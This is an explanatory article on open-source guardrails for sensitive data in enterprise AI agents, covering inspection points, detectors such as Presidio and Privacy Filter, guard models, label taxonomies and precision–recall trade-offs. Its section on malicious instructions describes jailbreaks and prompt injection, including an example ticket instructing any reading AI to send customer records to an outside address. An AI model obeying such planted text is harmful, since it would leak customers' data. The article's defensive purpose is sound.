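# Open-source guardrails for sensitive content in enterprise AI agents, and how reliable they are

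## What are these guardrails, and where do they sit in an agent's work?

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that inspects the text going into or coming out of the model and can act on what it finds. Companies use guardrails to catch personal data, secrets such as passwords and access keys, confidential business material, harmful content, and instructions that an outsider has planted to misdirect the model. Personal data, often called PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person or that someone could link to one. Many of these checks are free to download, but it is less clear how far a company can rely on them. Microsoft, for example, warns that *Presidio*, its library for finding personal data in text, may not find all sensitive information and that users should add other protections.

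The problem is harder for an agent than for a simple chatbot. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are ordinary pieces of software such as a database search or an email service. The model names a tool and supplies its inputs, and separate code runs it. OpenAI's developer guide *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), for example, builds an assistant for a private-equity firm. The model can request a tool that searches the firm's deals or one that writes a memo, and the firm's own code runs it. Other software can read the request before the tool runs.

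Sensitive text turns up at every step because an agent's tools connect to the systems where a company keeps it. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent framework with 66 built-in tools, including spreadsheet readers, web search and messaging. Whatever a tool returns goes back to the model, which typically rereads the conversation so far before choosing its next step. A card number in the first message can therefore be included in every later call to the model, and if an outside firm hosts the model, that firm receives the number again each time.

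### One support ticket, five inspection points

Suppose a customer named Anna Weber writes to an online shop that has charged her twice for a kettle. She includes her full card number so that somebody can find the payment. The shop's agent has to find the second charge, look up the refund rules and reply. A guardrail could inspect the text at five points along the way.

1. User input. The ticket arrives with a name, a card number and a complaint. A check here can keep the card number from reaching the model at all, though the agent may then lack the number it needs to find the payment.
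2. Retrieved documents. The agent searches the shop's files for the refund policy and for similar tickets. The policy may mention a refund limit that staff do not disclose, and the old tickets hold other customers' names and addresses. Anna sent none of this, so a check on her message cannot catch it.
3. Tool-call arguments. These are the values that the model fills in when it asks for a tool: here, Anna's name and card number, addressed to the payment system. The shop expects that data to go there. It would not expect the same values in a web search.
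4. Tool results. The payment system returns the two charges. If it returns the whole customer record, it also hands over a home address, a phone number and three years of orders, and a badly built tool may print an access key in an error message.
5. Final answer. The model drafts a reply, which might repeat the full card number in an email, quote the internal refund limit, or include a detail from someone else's ticket.

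An agent passes through the third and fourth points each time it uses a tool. If this one looks up the payment, opens a refund and sends an email, it passes through both points three times for a single ticket.

The scheme fits the categories in *Guardrail Types*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit. These include input rails, retrieval rails, execution rails (which cover both the arguments and the results of tool calls) and output rails. NVIDIA also has dialog rails, which steer a conversation. According to NVIDIA, input and output rails are the most common, so the middle steps in handling the ticket, where other people's data comes in, tend to get less attention.

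### Finding content and acting on it

A guardrail consists of a detector, which decides whether text contains a given class of content, and an action, which is whatever the system then does about it.

Presidio uses one module, the analyzer, to find personal data and another, the anonymizer, to change the text. An example on the *Presidio Anonymizer* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software, uses a sentence in which a man introduces himself as James Bond. In the analyzer's findings, each marked stretch of text, called a span, has a type (PERSON), start and end positions, and a confidence score of 0.8. The anonymizer takes these findings and a separate instruction to replace every PERSON with other characters. A developer can change the instruction to get a different result from the same findings.

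Guardrails usually flag, mask or block the sensitive content they detect. Flagging logs the detection but leaves the text unchanged, so Anna's card number still reaches the model. Masking replaces the detected text with a placeholder, so the model sees [CARD_1] instead of her card number. Blocking stops the whole request, response or tool call, so in this case the agent never starts on the ticket. agentgateway's *Regex filters* page describes a pattern detector that an operator can set to either "Reject" or "Mask", on both requests and responses.

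The names products give their checks don't reliably show which action a company has switched on. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a manual for the version of the toolkit in Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, includes a check named "detect sensitive data on input". In the manual's test, a message containing an email address returns the status "blocked". Another check, "mask sensitive data on input", uses the same Presidio detector but replaces the data instead.

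The separation also matters when reading test results, because published scores nearly always describe the detector, not the action it triggers. If a company sets its detector only to flag content, it will stop nothing, however good the detector is. A mediocre detector can halt an agent's work if it is set to block.

### The main kinds of project

Data-detection libraries such as Presidio find personal data in text and can remove or replace it.

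Toolkits chain several checks and run them at set points. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit of this kind. OpenAI's *Guardrails* runs its checks in "pre-flight", input and output stages. To use it, developers replace the ordinary OpenAI client in their code with a Guardrails component.

Guard models are language models trained or instructed to judge whether text breaks a content policy. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

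Gateways are network services that carry traffic between agents, models and tools and can check it as it passes. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes companies using them to control how agents reach tools and company data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Agentgateway is open source. LiteLLM's documentation describes another gateway, which accepts plug-in guardrails from many suppliers.

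These projects often incorporate one another. OpenAI's toolkit installs Presidio's analyzer, and NeMo Guardrails can call Presidio or Llama Guard. Red Hat offers a preview feature that places NeMo Guardrails behind a gateway to check tool calls, but does not recommend it for production. agentgateway can run a fast pattern check first and send whatever passes to an external moderation service. Two products with different names may therefore use the same detector and miss the same sensitive content.

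A gateway or proxy is practical because nobody needs to rewrite the agent. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses a proxy to inspect requests from an example customer-service agent for a bank, without changing the agent's code.

Guard models classify a text, whereas data-detection libraries locate sensitive data within it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the policy categories it violates. Granite Guardian answers yes or no to a criterion, which the user can write; IBM gives the example of asking whether a message contains personal information. A company can use either verdict to flag or block text, but neither marks the words that triggered it, so masking Anna's card number requires a detector that reports where the number is. *Qwen3Guard Technical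 Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a middle verdict, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context, and lets each operator decide whether to treat such text as safe or unsafe.

Guard models were developed partly because researchers were dissatisfied with the services websites used to moderate user posts. Inan and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that none of the services they looked at distinguished risks in a user's request from risks in an AI system's answer, and that each enforced one fixed policy. A year later, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, extended the approach to detect answers that the retrieved documents do not support. IBM has since added a check for tool calls that do not match the user's request or the tool's definition. The latest version listed by Ollama, a service for running models locally, is Granite Guardian 4.1, from April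 2026.

### Open code, open weights and running the filter in-house

Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source code under the terms of its licence. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Presidio under the permissive MIT licence. If Presidio misses a card number because of a faulty pattern, a developer can find and fix the pattern. Open weights are a model's trained numerical parameters, released for download. A company can run such a model and often train it further, but it can't find out why the model allowed a particular message by reading several billion parameters. The release may also leave out the training data, and the licence may restrict use.

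People use the term "open-source" loosely. Padhi and colleagues apply it to Granite Guardian. Its models and Qwen3Guard both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A buyer learns more from asking what is available (the program, the weights, the training data) and on what terms than from the label.

The main reason to run an open-source filter on the company's own machines is that a filter has to read the text it checks. If the filter is another firm's online service, the shop has to send Anna's card number to that firm to keep it from the firm that hosts the model. agentgateway's *Content safety and PII protection* page lists keeping sensitive information from model providers as a purpose of such filtering, and only a check on the company's own machines does this without adding a new recipient. Inan and colleagues had further reasons for releasing their weights. They wanted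 users to be able to adapt the model to their own needs and not depend on paid services with limited capacity.

The simpler checks are technically easy to run in-house. Red Hat's manual describes Presidio and pattern-matching checks that work entirely offline, with no call to a language model. Guard models need more hardware, though Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 model, at 7 billion, partly to keep running costs down.

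However, an open-source toolkit does not guarantee that text stays inside the company. Red Hat notes that some checks in the original NeMo Guardrails depend on closed, paid third-party services, and it has removed those checks from its own version. A company that installs the original has to find out where each check sends its text.

### Recall, precision, F1 and false positives

OpenAI's guide advises developers to measure their guardrails by precision and recall, and most published tests use the same terms. An invented example shows the arithmetic. The shop tries a card-number detector on a month of tickets that contain 10,000 strings of digits. A staff member has already checked the strings by hand and found that 100 are card numbers and the other 9,900 are order numbers, tracking codes and dates.

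| | Detector marks it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other digits | 30 | 9,870 | 9,900 |

Suppose a text contains 100 sensitive items, and a detector marks 120 strings, 90 of which are sensitive. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of marked strings that are sensitive, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. The other 30 marked strings are false positives. Guard models usually judge whole messages instead of strings, but the calculations are the same.

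Red Hat's manual contains a plausible false positive. One of its sample rules checks for the word "password" and blocks a message in which the user mentions having a password for the system without giving it. That message is harmless if the aim is to catch passwords themselves.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is 82% for the shop's detector. It stays close to the lower of the two figures. A detector that marked all 10,000 strings would have 100% recall and 1% precision, so its F1 would be 2%, while an ordinary average would be about 50%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use when sensitive items are rare. The shop's detector has an accuracy of 99.6%, but one that never marked anything would have 99%.

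F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, which a company may not want. Suppose a second detector finds only 75 of the 100 card numbers and produces 8 false positives. It has 75% recall, 90% precision and the same F1 of 82%, but it misses 25 card numbers, while the first misses 10. A shop that mostly fears leaks would choose the first detector, but one whose agent stalls whenever an order number disappears from a ticket might reasonably prefer the second.

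## What kinds of content do they look for?

The shop's staff member could check the card numbers by hand because people agree on what a card number is. They agree much less about what makes an address private, a figure confidential or a request harmful. Each project defines these categories in its own list of labels, so a detector's recall and precision are meaningful only relative to that list.

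### Names, contact details and identifying numbers

Direct identifiers, such as Anna Weber's name, email address and phone number, point to a particular person. Presidio and Privacy Filter both look for them. Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, marks spans of personal data and secrets with eight labels. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists 42 types, 30 of them specific to one country.

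| Content | Presidio | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Names | PERSON | private_person |
| Email addresses and phone numbers | EMAIL_ADDRESS, PHONE_NUMBER | private_email, private_phone |
| Places | LOCATION | private_address |
| Dates | DATE_TIME | private_date |
| Web and network addresses | URL, IP_ADDRESS | private_url |
| Card, bank and cryptocurrency numbers | CREDIT_CARD, IBAN_CODE, US_BANK_NUMBER, CRYPTO | account_number |
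| Government, tax and company numbers | 29 national types, such as US_SSN and UK_NHS | account_number |
| Passwords and access keys | none | secret |
| Nationality, religion, politics | NRP | none |
| Health | MEDICAL_LICENSE (licence numbers only) | none |
| Criminal record | none | none |

Labels in the same row can have different definitions. Presidio defines LOCATION as a named place, such as a city, country or mountain, without mentioning street addresses. Privacy Filter defines private_address as a specific location or address associated with a private person. By these definitions, Presidio would mark "Hamburg" and leave Anna's street and house number, while Privacy Filter would do roughly the reverse.

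The categories for dates differ even more. DATE_TIME covers any date or period, but private_date covers only those that identify a private person, such as a date of birth. If Anna writes that the shop charged her twice on 3 March, a check that masks every DATE_TIME removes the date the agent needs to find the payment.

Presidio has more specific labels than Privacy Filter for financial and government numbers, so a company can mask card numbers and leave tax numbers alone. Privacy Filter puts both under account_number, and when OpenAI tested the model on a public dataset, it also counted passport, driving-licence and social security numbers under that label. A company using Privacy Filter that needs passport numbers for an identity check but wants to hide card numbers cannot separate them by label. *Contains PII*, a check in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, uses Presidio's types and adds card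 security codes and the BIC/SWIFT codes that identify banks. Developers must name the types they want it to find.

National coverage is patchy. Microsoft's page lists numbers from eleven countries, but no tax or identity number from Germany or France. Contributors keep adding more, and Microsoft's *Changelog* (2026) records the addition of Nigerian identity numbers and UK passports in March 2026. It also shows that in July 2025 the project switched off eleven recognisers (the components that each find a type of data) by default because they caused false positives. These cover Australian, Indian, Singaporean and Spanish numbers, and a company that needs them has to turn them back on.

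### Passwords and access keys

Presidio's list has no type for passwords or keys, so a standard Presidio check has no label for an access key in a tool's error message.

Privacy Filter has a label called `secret`, which covers API keys, passwords and other credentials. OpenAI deliberately excluded sample keys and placeholder values because they are common in developer documentation and don't give access to anything. The label doesn't identify which service a key belongs to, which someone would need to know to cancel the key.

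Specialised secret scanners take the opposite approach and keep a separate detector for each kind of credential. The set of detectors needs constant updating because new services bring new formats. GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.159* (2026) lists 19 detectors and checkers added in a single release of a commercial product, including some for Azure, Oracle and SAP tokens.

### Health, religion and criminal records

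If Anna adds that she needs the refund quickly because she is off work for chemotherapy, a filter can remove her name and card number but still let the health information through. Data-protection law often treats such information as a special category, but the open tools provide little coverage of it.

Presidio's NRP type marks a person's nationality, religious group or political group. Presidio's main list has no type for diagnoses, though MEDICAL_LICENSE finds licence numbers and UK_NHS finds patient numbers. Microsoft says the project added a machine-learning recogniser for clinical terms in March 2026. Privacy Filter has no label for health or religion. OpenAI says the filter's training policy gives priority to personal identifiers and often preserves context that is not strongly tied to a person.

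Neither tool has a label for criminal records. A sentence about a theft conviction in a job applicant's file has no number or fixed format, so a company that wants to catch it will probably have to describe the category itself and test the result.

### Harmful content

Harmful content includes instructions for making a weapon, abuse aimed at a colleague and encouragement of self-harm. Guard models screen for it using categories that are looser than most labels for personal data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines nine categories, and NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has 23. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow with 16 safety categories and a separate classification for attempts to manipulate the model. The table groups most of these labels by subject.

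| Subject | Qwen3Guard | NVIDIA Safety Guard | AprielGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | Violent | Violence; Threat; Guns and Illegal Weapons | Toxic Content; Security Threats |
| Other crime | Non-violent Illegal Acts | Criminal Planning/Confessions; Controlled/Regulated Substances; Fraud/Deception; Malware; Illegal Activity | Illegal Activities; Fraud or Deceptive Action; Security Threats |
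| Sexual content | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Sexual; Sexual (minor) | Adult Content |
| Self-harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | Suicide and Self Harm | within Persuasion and Manipulation |
| Hate and insults | Unethical Acts | Hate/Identity Hate; Harassment; Profanity | Toxic Content; Unfair Representation; Defamation |
| Falsehood and politics | Politically Sensitive Topics | Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy | Erosion of Trust in Public Information; Propagating Misconceptions/False Beliefs; Influence Operations |
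| Copying | Copyright Violation | Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism | Violation of Personal Property |
| Personal data | Personally Identifiable Information | PII/Privacy | Privacy Infringement |
| Advice and business conduct | none | Unauthorized Advice; High Risk Gov Decision Making | Risky Financial Practices; Trade and Compliance |
| Manipulating the model | Jailbreak (input only) | none | separate verdict |

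A bank worried about its agent giving investment advice would find a plausible category in NVIDIA's list but none in Qwen3Guard's. Category names can also mislead. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers only deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures, so it excludes ordinary political argument. Kasundra and colleagues pair each prohibition with something the text may do, to prevent a common confusion. Their fraud category, for example, prohibits text that carries out a scam but allows text that teaches people to recognise one.

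The built-in criteria in IBM's Granite Guardian include profanity and "evasiveness", meaning an answer that avoids the question without sufficient reason. None of them covers personal data, so a company has to add its own criterion for it, as IBM does in its example.

General categories work less well when recognising the harm requires specialist knowledge. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request may be for help misleading investors. A general guard model may classify it as harmless. The team collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and used them to generate harmful and harmless requests for training a specialised guard model.

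Their labelling shows how unsettled the categories are. Three language models labelled each sample, and the team kept it only if at least two chose the same category. If all three labelled a text harmful but each chose a different kind of harm, the team discarded it. This rule removed only 4.8% of the specialist samples, but those were the ambiguous ones, and a filter in real use will still have to classify texts like them.

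### Malicious instructions

A malicious instruction is meant to make the model disregard its rules or its task. The user may write it, which is usually called a jailbreak, or an outsider may plant it in a document the agent will read, which is called a prompt injection. For example, an old support ticket could contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to send customer records to an outside address.

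Manipulation needs its own label because a manipulative prompt may contain nothing harmful in the ordinary sense. Kasundra and colleagues therefore judge safety and manipulation separately. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe but not manipulative, while an attempt to override the model's instructions to get a harmless reply is manipulative but safe. However, their guidance for generating explanations of the training examples is inconsistent with this separation, because it treats a manipulative request with a harmless aim as non-adversarial.

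For agents, much depends on where a guardrail's definition places the threat. Qwen3Guard applies its Jailbreak label only to input, so a company that wants to check a retrieved ticket would have to submit it as user input. IBM defines jailbreaking as manipulating an AI to generate harmful, undesired or inappropriate content. An instruction to send records to the wrong address doesn't fit that definition well, because the harm comes from what the agent does rather than the content it generates. For this reason, Kasundra and colleagues included tool calls and execution traces in their training data.

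### What a company has to write itself

Open tools come with definitions that a company can use on the first day for names and contact details, card and bank numbers, government-issued numbers from supported countries, and common kinds of harmful content. Some tools also cover credentials. Ready-made labels for manipulation exist too, but there is less agreement about what they mean.

Company-confidential material has no such starting point. The shop's internal refund limit might be 150 euros, and nothing in that figure distinguishes it from the price of a kettle. The same goes for a project's code name or the discount promised to one large customer. Of the lists above, AprielGuard's comes closest, with a phrase in its category for dangerous information that covers leaked financial data and government secrets. But that phrase doesn't specify which of the shop's figures are public.

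A fixed list of labels cannot cover these secrets. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter's labels cannot change while it runs, and that a company wanting a different policy must train the model further. Presidio is easier to extend. Microsoft's documentation describes recognisers built from a list of forbidden terms, a text pattern or other rules. A term list will reliably catch a code name spelled as expected, but not a description of the project that leaves the name out.

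Several guard models accept a policy in ordinary language instead, which could in principle cover such a description. *SingGuard* takes the company's rules as part of each request, so the model doesn't need retraining when a rule changes. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, which NVIDIA (2026) released in June, has a custom-policy mode that can give a short explanation before its verdict. With these models, the company has to know what its secrets are and write them down clearly. IBM warns that custom criteria for Granite Guardian need testing.

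Whether a request is off-topic also depends on the company's rules. If a customer asks the shop's agent to write a school essay, the request is harmless, but the shop may not want to pay for the answer. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* can check whether a request is on topic, which NVIDIA calls topic-following, but the shop has to define the topic.

A company needs a list of permitted sites to catch disallowed links, because the labels in Presidio and Privacy Filter don't distinguish a link to the shop's own help page from one to a fraudulent copy. Presidio's URL type marks web addresses in general, and Privacy Filter marks those meant for a private audience or identifying a private person. A link to a permitted site can still leak data, because software often puts data in the address. OpenAI designed its Contains PII check to find email addresses in links.

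### Private people and public ones

Most labels in OpenAI's Privacy Filter begin with "private" and apply only to private people. The private_person label covers a private person's name, and private_phone covers a number associated with one. Presidio's PERSON label covers any full name. If a message from Anna names the German chancellor, Presidio's definition includes both names, while Privacy Filter's includes only Anna's.

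The narrower aim is reasonable, because an agent that summarises the news or answers questions about legislation is of little use if a filter removes every politician's name. But it is often unclear from the text whether someone is a public figure. A local councillor, a company director or a person briefly in the news could count as either public or private, and OpenAI lists among the model's known errors that it masks public entities in ambiguous contexts.

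The narrower aim also leaves a gap. Read literally, OpenAI's definitions exclude a government minister's home address and phone number, because the minister is not a private person. Many companies would want to mask both. They could use Presidio alongside Privacy Filter, or train Privacy Filter on their own examples, but they would first have to notice the gap.

### The same fact, a different recipient

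An agent can include Anna's home address in an email to her, but not in a reply to another customer. The address and its correct label are the same in both messages, so whether the agent should send it depends on the destination. Likewise, the agent can send her card number to the payment system, but not to a web search.

Some categories reflect this in their wording. Qwen3Guard's category for personal data covers "unauthorized sharing or disclosure", and AprielGuard's covers unauthorised data sharing. Whether Anna has authorised something, or whether a member of staff has the right to read her file, is usually recorded outside the message. A model that sees only the text has to guess from its tone and setting. It may pass a polite email that sends one customer's details to another, because the email looks like normal service.

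Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", does not fill the gap, although its definition mentions harm that depends on context. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers trained stricter and more lenient versions of the model and marked as controversial the texts on which the versions disagreed. The verdict therefore identifies borderline wording. Whether the message with Anna's address is appropriate depends on who reads it, even if its wording is not borderline.

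A company can handle the difference with rules that combine a type of data with a destination, such as allowing card numbers only in calls to the payment system. OpenAI leaves these decisions to the software around Privacy Filter. That software receives the marked spans and can mask them, replace them or send them to a person for review. It can base its choice on which tool the agent is calling and whose account is open, if someone has connected it to those records.

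## How does a guardrail decide that text is sensitive?

A rule that allows card numbers only in calls to the payment system depends on a detector that recognises them. Detectors work in six main ways, and many products combine several. These range from comparing characters with a fixed pattern, which needs almost no computing power, to having a large language model read a written policy and reason about each message, which needs the most.

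### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the shape of text. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* shows the pattern Presidio uses for card numbers. It matches four digits starting with 1, 3, 4, 6 or 50 to 55, followed by three more groups of three or four digits (the last may have five), with an optional hyphen or space between groups. The software reports where each match starts and ends, which is the information needed to mask it.

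A long order number can have the same shape as a card number, so detectors often add a checksum, a calculation on the digits that most random numbers fail. Card numbers use the Luhn formula. *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), from the payment-card industry's standards body, PCI SSC, gives the steps. An easy number to try them on is 4242 4242 4242 4242, a test number from the payment company Stripe.

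1. Starting with the second digit from the right, double every other digit. Here those are the eight 4s, which become 8s.
2. Subtract 9 from any doubled digit above 9. There are none here. (PCI SSC's page has "greater than 10", which would give the wrong total for a doubled 5.)
3. Add the doubled digits to the ones left alone. Eight 8s make 64 and eight 2s make 16, so the total is 80.
4. Divide by 10. There is no remainder, so the number passes.

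If Anna mistypes the last digit as 3, the total is 81 and the number fails. The formula catches every error in a single digit. But for any first fifteen digits, one of the ten possible last digits will pass, so about 10% of random sixteen-digit order numbers would pass too. The formula also does not show whether a bank has issued the number, as PCI SSC notes. Stripe's test number passes even though it does not belong to a real card.

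Developers also have to decide what to do with a number that fails the check. Document software from PDF Tools discards it by default, but a "relaxed" mode keeps the match and lowers its confidence score by 0.30. The company recommends this mode for documents where people may have miscopied card numbers. Support tickets fit that description, and a strict check would ignore Anna's mistyped number and let it through with fifteen of its sixteen digits correct.

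A pattern without a score has no threshold because text either matches it or doesn't. A developer can make the check stricter by rewriting the pattern or requiring a checksum. Matching also doesn't take the text's meaning into account. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes rule-based systems as highly precise for emails, phone numbers and identifiers but weaker on names and free-form addresses, which have no fixed format.

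### Names, context words and scores

Presidio handles names by adding named-entity recognition (NER), a machine-learning method that finds names of people, places and organisations from the words around them. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes the parts, which work roughly in this order:

1. A language-processing engine, by default the open-source library spaCy, splits the message into words, finds the dictionary form of each and marks likely names.
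2. Each recogniser applies its patterns, the NER results or other rules, and gives every finding a score from 0 to 1.
3. A context component raises the score if a telling word, such as "phone", appears nearby.
4. The analyzer drops any result that scores below a threshold.

Microsoft publishes a log that shows this for a message in which "Bart Simpson" gives his card and phone numbers. The name gets a score of 0.85 from spaCy. The phone number starts at 0.5 and gains 0.35 from the word "phone". The card number starts at 0.3, because its pattern is weak, and ends at 1.0. The log lists the word "credit" as the source of that whole increase, but the standard bonus for a context word is only 0.35, so the rest must come from the checksum, which the log records as passed.

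Context matters most for very weak patterns. Microsoft's *Example 6* builds a recogniser for US zip codes, which are five digits, like many other numbers, so the developer gives the pattern a score of only 0.01. When "zip" appears in the sentence, Presidio adds 0.35, gets 0.36, and raises that to 0.4, its minimum for any match with context. A developer can also supply context that isn't in the text, such as the name of a database column. This is useful for agents, because tools often return bare values that only the field name explains. The standard component compares single words, so a company that needs a phrase as context has to write its own component.

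These scores look like probabilities but aren't. A person chose the score of 0.01 for zip codes. Microsoft's examples give the same 0.85 to "Bart Simpson" and, in its guide to customising Presidio, to "Roberto" and "Broad st.", so the score is a poor guide to how sure the NER model was of each one. Presidio marked "Broad st." as a LOCATION, although the written definition of that type doesn't mention streets. An NER model learns what to mark from examples, so the definition in the manual doesn't affect what it marks.

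The threshold differs a great deal between products that use the same detector:

- Presidio itself has a default of 0, according to Microsoft, so it returns everything, including a lone five-digit number at 0.01.
- NVIDIA uses 0.2 in NeMo Guardrails, and lets developers set separate values for input, output and retrieved documents.
- deepset uses 0.35 in Haystack, a framework for building AI applications.
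- Equalify, a university project that checks course materials, uses 0.85.

Equalify's filter would miss a phone number that scores 0.5 because the word "phone" doesn't appear beside it, while the other filters would all catch it. Equalify has also turned off detection of names, places and dates because the NER model often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for them. A buyer who knows only that a product uses Presidio therefore knows very little about what it will catch.

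The log helps with tuning, but Microsoft warns that it can't explain why Presidio missed something, only why it detected something. The log can also leak sensitive data. The published example includes every word of the message, with all four parts of the card number. Logging is off by default, and a company that turns it on has to protect the logs as carefully as the tickets.

### A label for every token

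OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaces the collection of recognisers with one model that labels every token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI started with a small generative model, which predicts the next token, and replaced its output layer with one that scores labels. The converted model can use the words on both sides of a token to label it, and it labels a whole text in one pass, whereas a generative model produces its answer one token at a time. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses about 50 million for any one token, so it can run on a laptop.

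Each of the eight categories has four labels, so that it is clear where one item stops and the next begins. They mark the beginning, inside and end of a span, and a span that consists of a single token. A background label for everything else brings the total to 33. The example below, a sentence from OpenAI's documentation, treats each word as one token.

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Ben | begin private_person |
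| Morgan | end private_person |
| lives | background |
| at | background |
| 12 | begin private_address |
| 3rd | inside private_address |
| St. | end private_address |

The output is "<PRIVATE_PERSON> lives at <PRIVATE_ADDRESS>". If the sentence had only the first name, "Ben" would get the single-token form.

Taking the most likely label for each token separately can produce an impossible result. Suppose the model gave these invented probabilities for the address:

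| Token | Begin | Inside | End | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| St. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

If each label were chosen separately, the result would be begin, background, end. This sequence is invalid because an address can't stop in the middle, and a filter that accepted it might leave "3rd" in the text. Privacy Filter instead picks the highest-scoring sequence that follows the rules, for example that only "inside" or "end" of the same category may follow "begin". Begin, inside, end scores 0.90 × 0.44 × 0.90, or about 0.36. The next best valid sequence, background throughout, scores about 0.003.

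Three tokens with 33 possible labels each have 35,937 possible label sequences, and a long email has far too many to list. The Viterbi algorithm avoids listing them by moving through the text one token at a time. For each label the current token could have, it keeps only the best valid sequence ending in that label. After the last token, it picks the best remaining sequence.

The decoder also has six adjustable biases that make certain steps between labels more or less likely. The steps are staying in the background, entering a span, continuing it, closing it, returning to the background and going straight into another span. A company can raise recall to reduce leaks by making the decoder more likely to enter and continue spans, or raise precision to keep the text intact by making it more likely to stay in the background.

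Suppose the word "Jordan" in a message has a probability of 0.6 for background and 0.4 for a single-token name. With all biases at zero, the filter does not mask it. A bias of 0.5 on entering a span multiplies the name's score by about 1.65, to 0.66, which exceeds the 0.6 for background, so the filter masks the word. The same setting would mask "Jordan" in a sentence about the country if the model's probabilities were similar. The biases can't be adjusted for names only, because each one applies to all eight categories.

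Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation for developers who build Privacy Filter into apps, lists the six settings, which all default to zero. It says that positive values encourage a step, but its note on entering spans says that lower values increase recall. The note contradicts the general rule, which matches OpenAI's description, so a developer who lowered the value to increase recall would make the filter miss more sensitive text.

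OpenAI chose its own settings by comparing precision, recall, F1 and F2 on texts kept out of training. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The two card-number detectors in the shop's test have the same F1 of 82%, but the one that finds 90 of the 100 cards has an F2 of 87%, and the one that finds 75 has an F2 of 78%.

Privacy Filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a token's scores can be affected only by text within 1,024 tokens of it. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on only 128 tokens to either side, so information passed from layer to layer can travel at most 8 × 128 tokens. OpenAI tested cases in which a writer says early on that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI thinks the likely reason is a lack of such examples in training, but beyond 1,024 tokens the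 design alone would prevent the model from connecting the two passages.

The model also doesn't always keep to its written categories. In a sample email that OpenAI published with the release, the masked version hides a product's launch date, which identifies no private person. An agent working from the masked email couldn't add the launch to a calendar because it wouldn't have the date.

### Labels supplied at run time

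A company has to retrain Privacy Filter to add a category, but a developer using the GLiNER family of models can add one by typing its name. *GLiNER* (2023) introduced this approach as a cheaper alternative to asking a large language model to find entities.

*GliLem* (2024), which applies GLiNER to Estonian, describes how GLiNER works. The software joins the label names and the text into one input, with a separator between them, and an encoder (a model that turns text into lists of numbers) processes both together. One added component then represents each candidate span, and another represents each label. The model scores how well each span matches each label, and the software keeps the matches above a threshold. GLiNER can handle labels it wasn't trained on because its training data had about 13,000 entity types, so it learned to match text to descriptions in general.

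*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) adapts a later version to personal data. In the paper's example, the model receives a sentence containing an email address and a phone number, the labels "email", "phone_number" and "person", and a threshold of 0.5. It returns each match with its exact position and a confidence score. A developer can add a description to a label if its name is unclear.

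The model was trained on 42 types of information, some of which separate details that broader types would combine. It has separate labels for passport numbers and payment cards, and for dates of birth and transaction dates, so a filter could hide Anna's birthday but leave the date the shop charged her twice. It can also label overlapping spans of text. If a web address contains an access token, the model can mark both the whole address and the access token, and the company can choose which to mask. Privacy Filter can't do that, because it gives each token (a word or part of a word) only one label.

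This flexibility takes extra computation, because the model has to process the labels again with every text. Minko and colleagues describe a variant that processes labels and text separately, so a company with a fixed list of labels can process them once and store the results. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) extends this variant to very large sets of labels. The drawback is that the variant lacks joint processing of text and labels, which Minko and colleagues say gives the richest interaction between them.

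A label is still only a name and perhaps a short description. If the shop used the label "refund limit", the model might find "150 euros" in a sentence that calls it a limit. It would have more trouble with a rule that staff may disclose the limit only to business customers, because that depends on facts outside the span. Zaratiana and colleagues found that their GLiNER model also makes the usual mistakes with names, sometimes labelling common nouns, organisations and products as people. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each label, so a shop could require a higher score for names than for card numbers.

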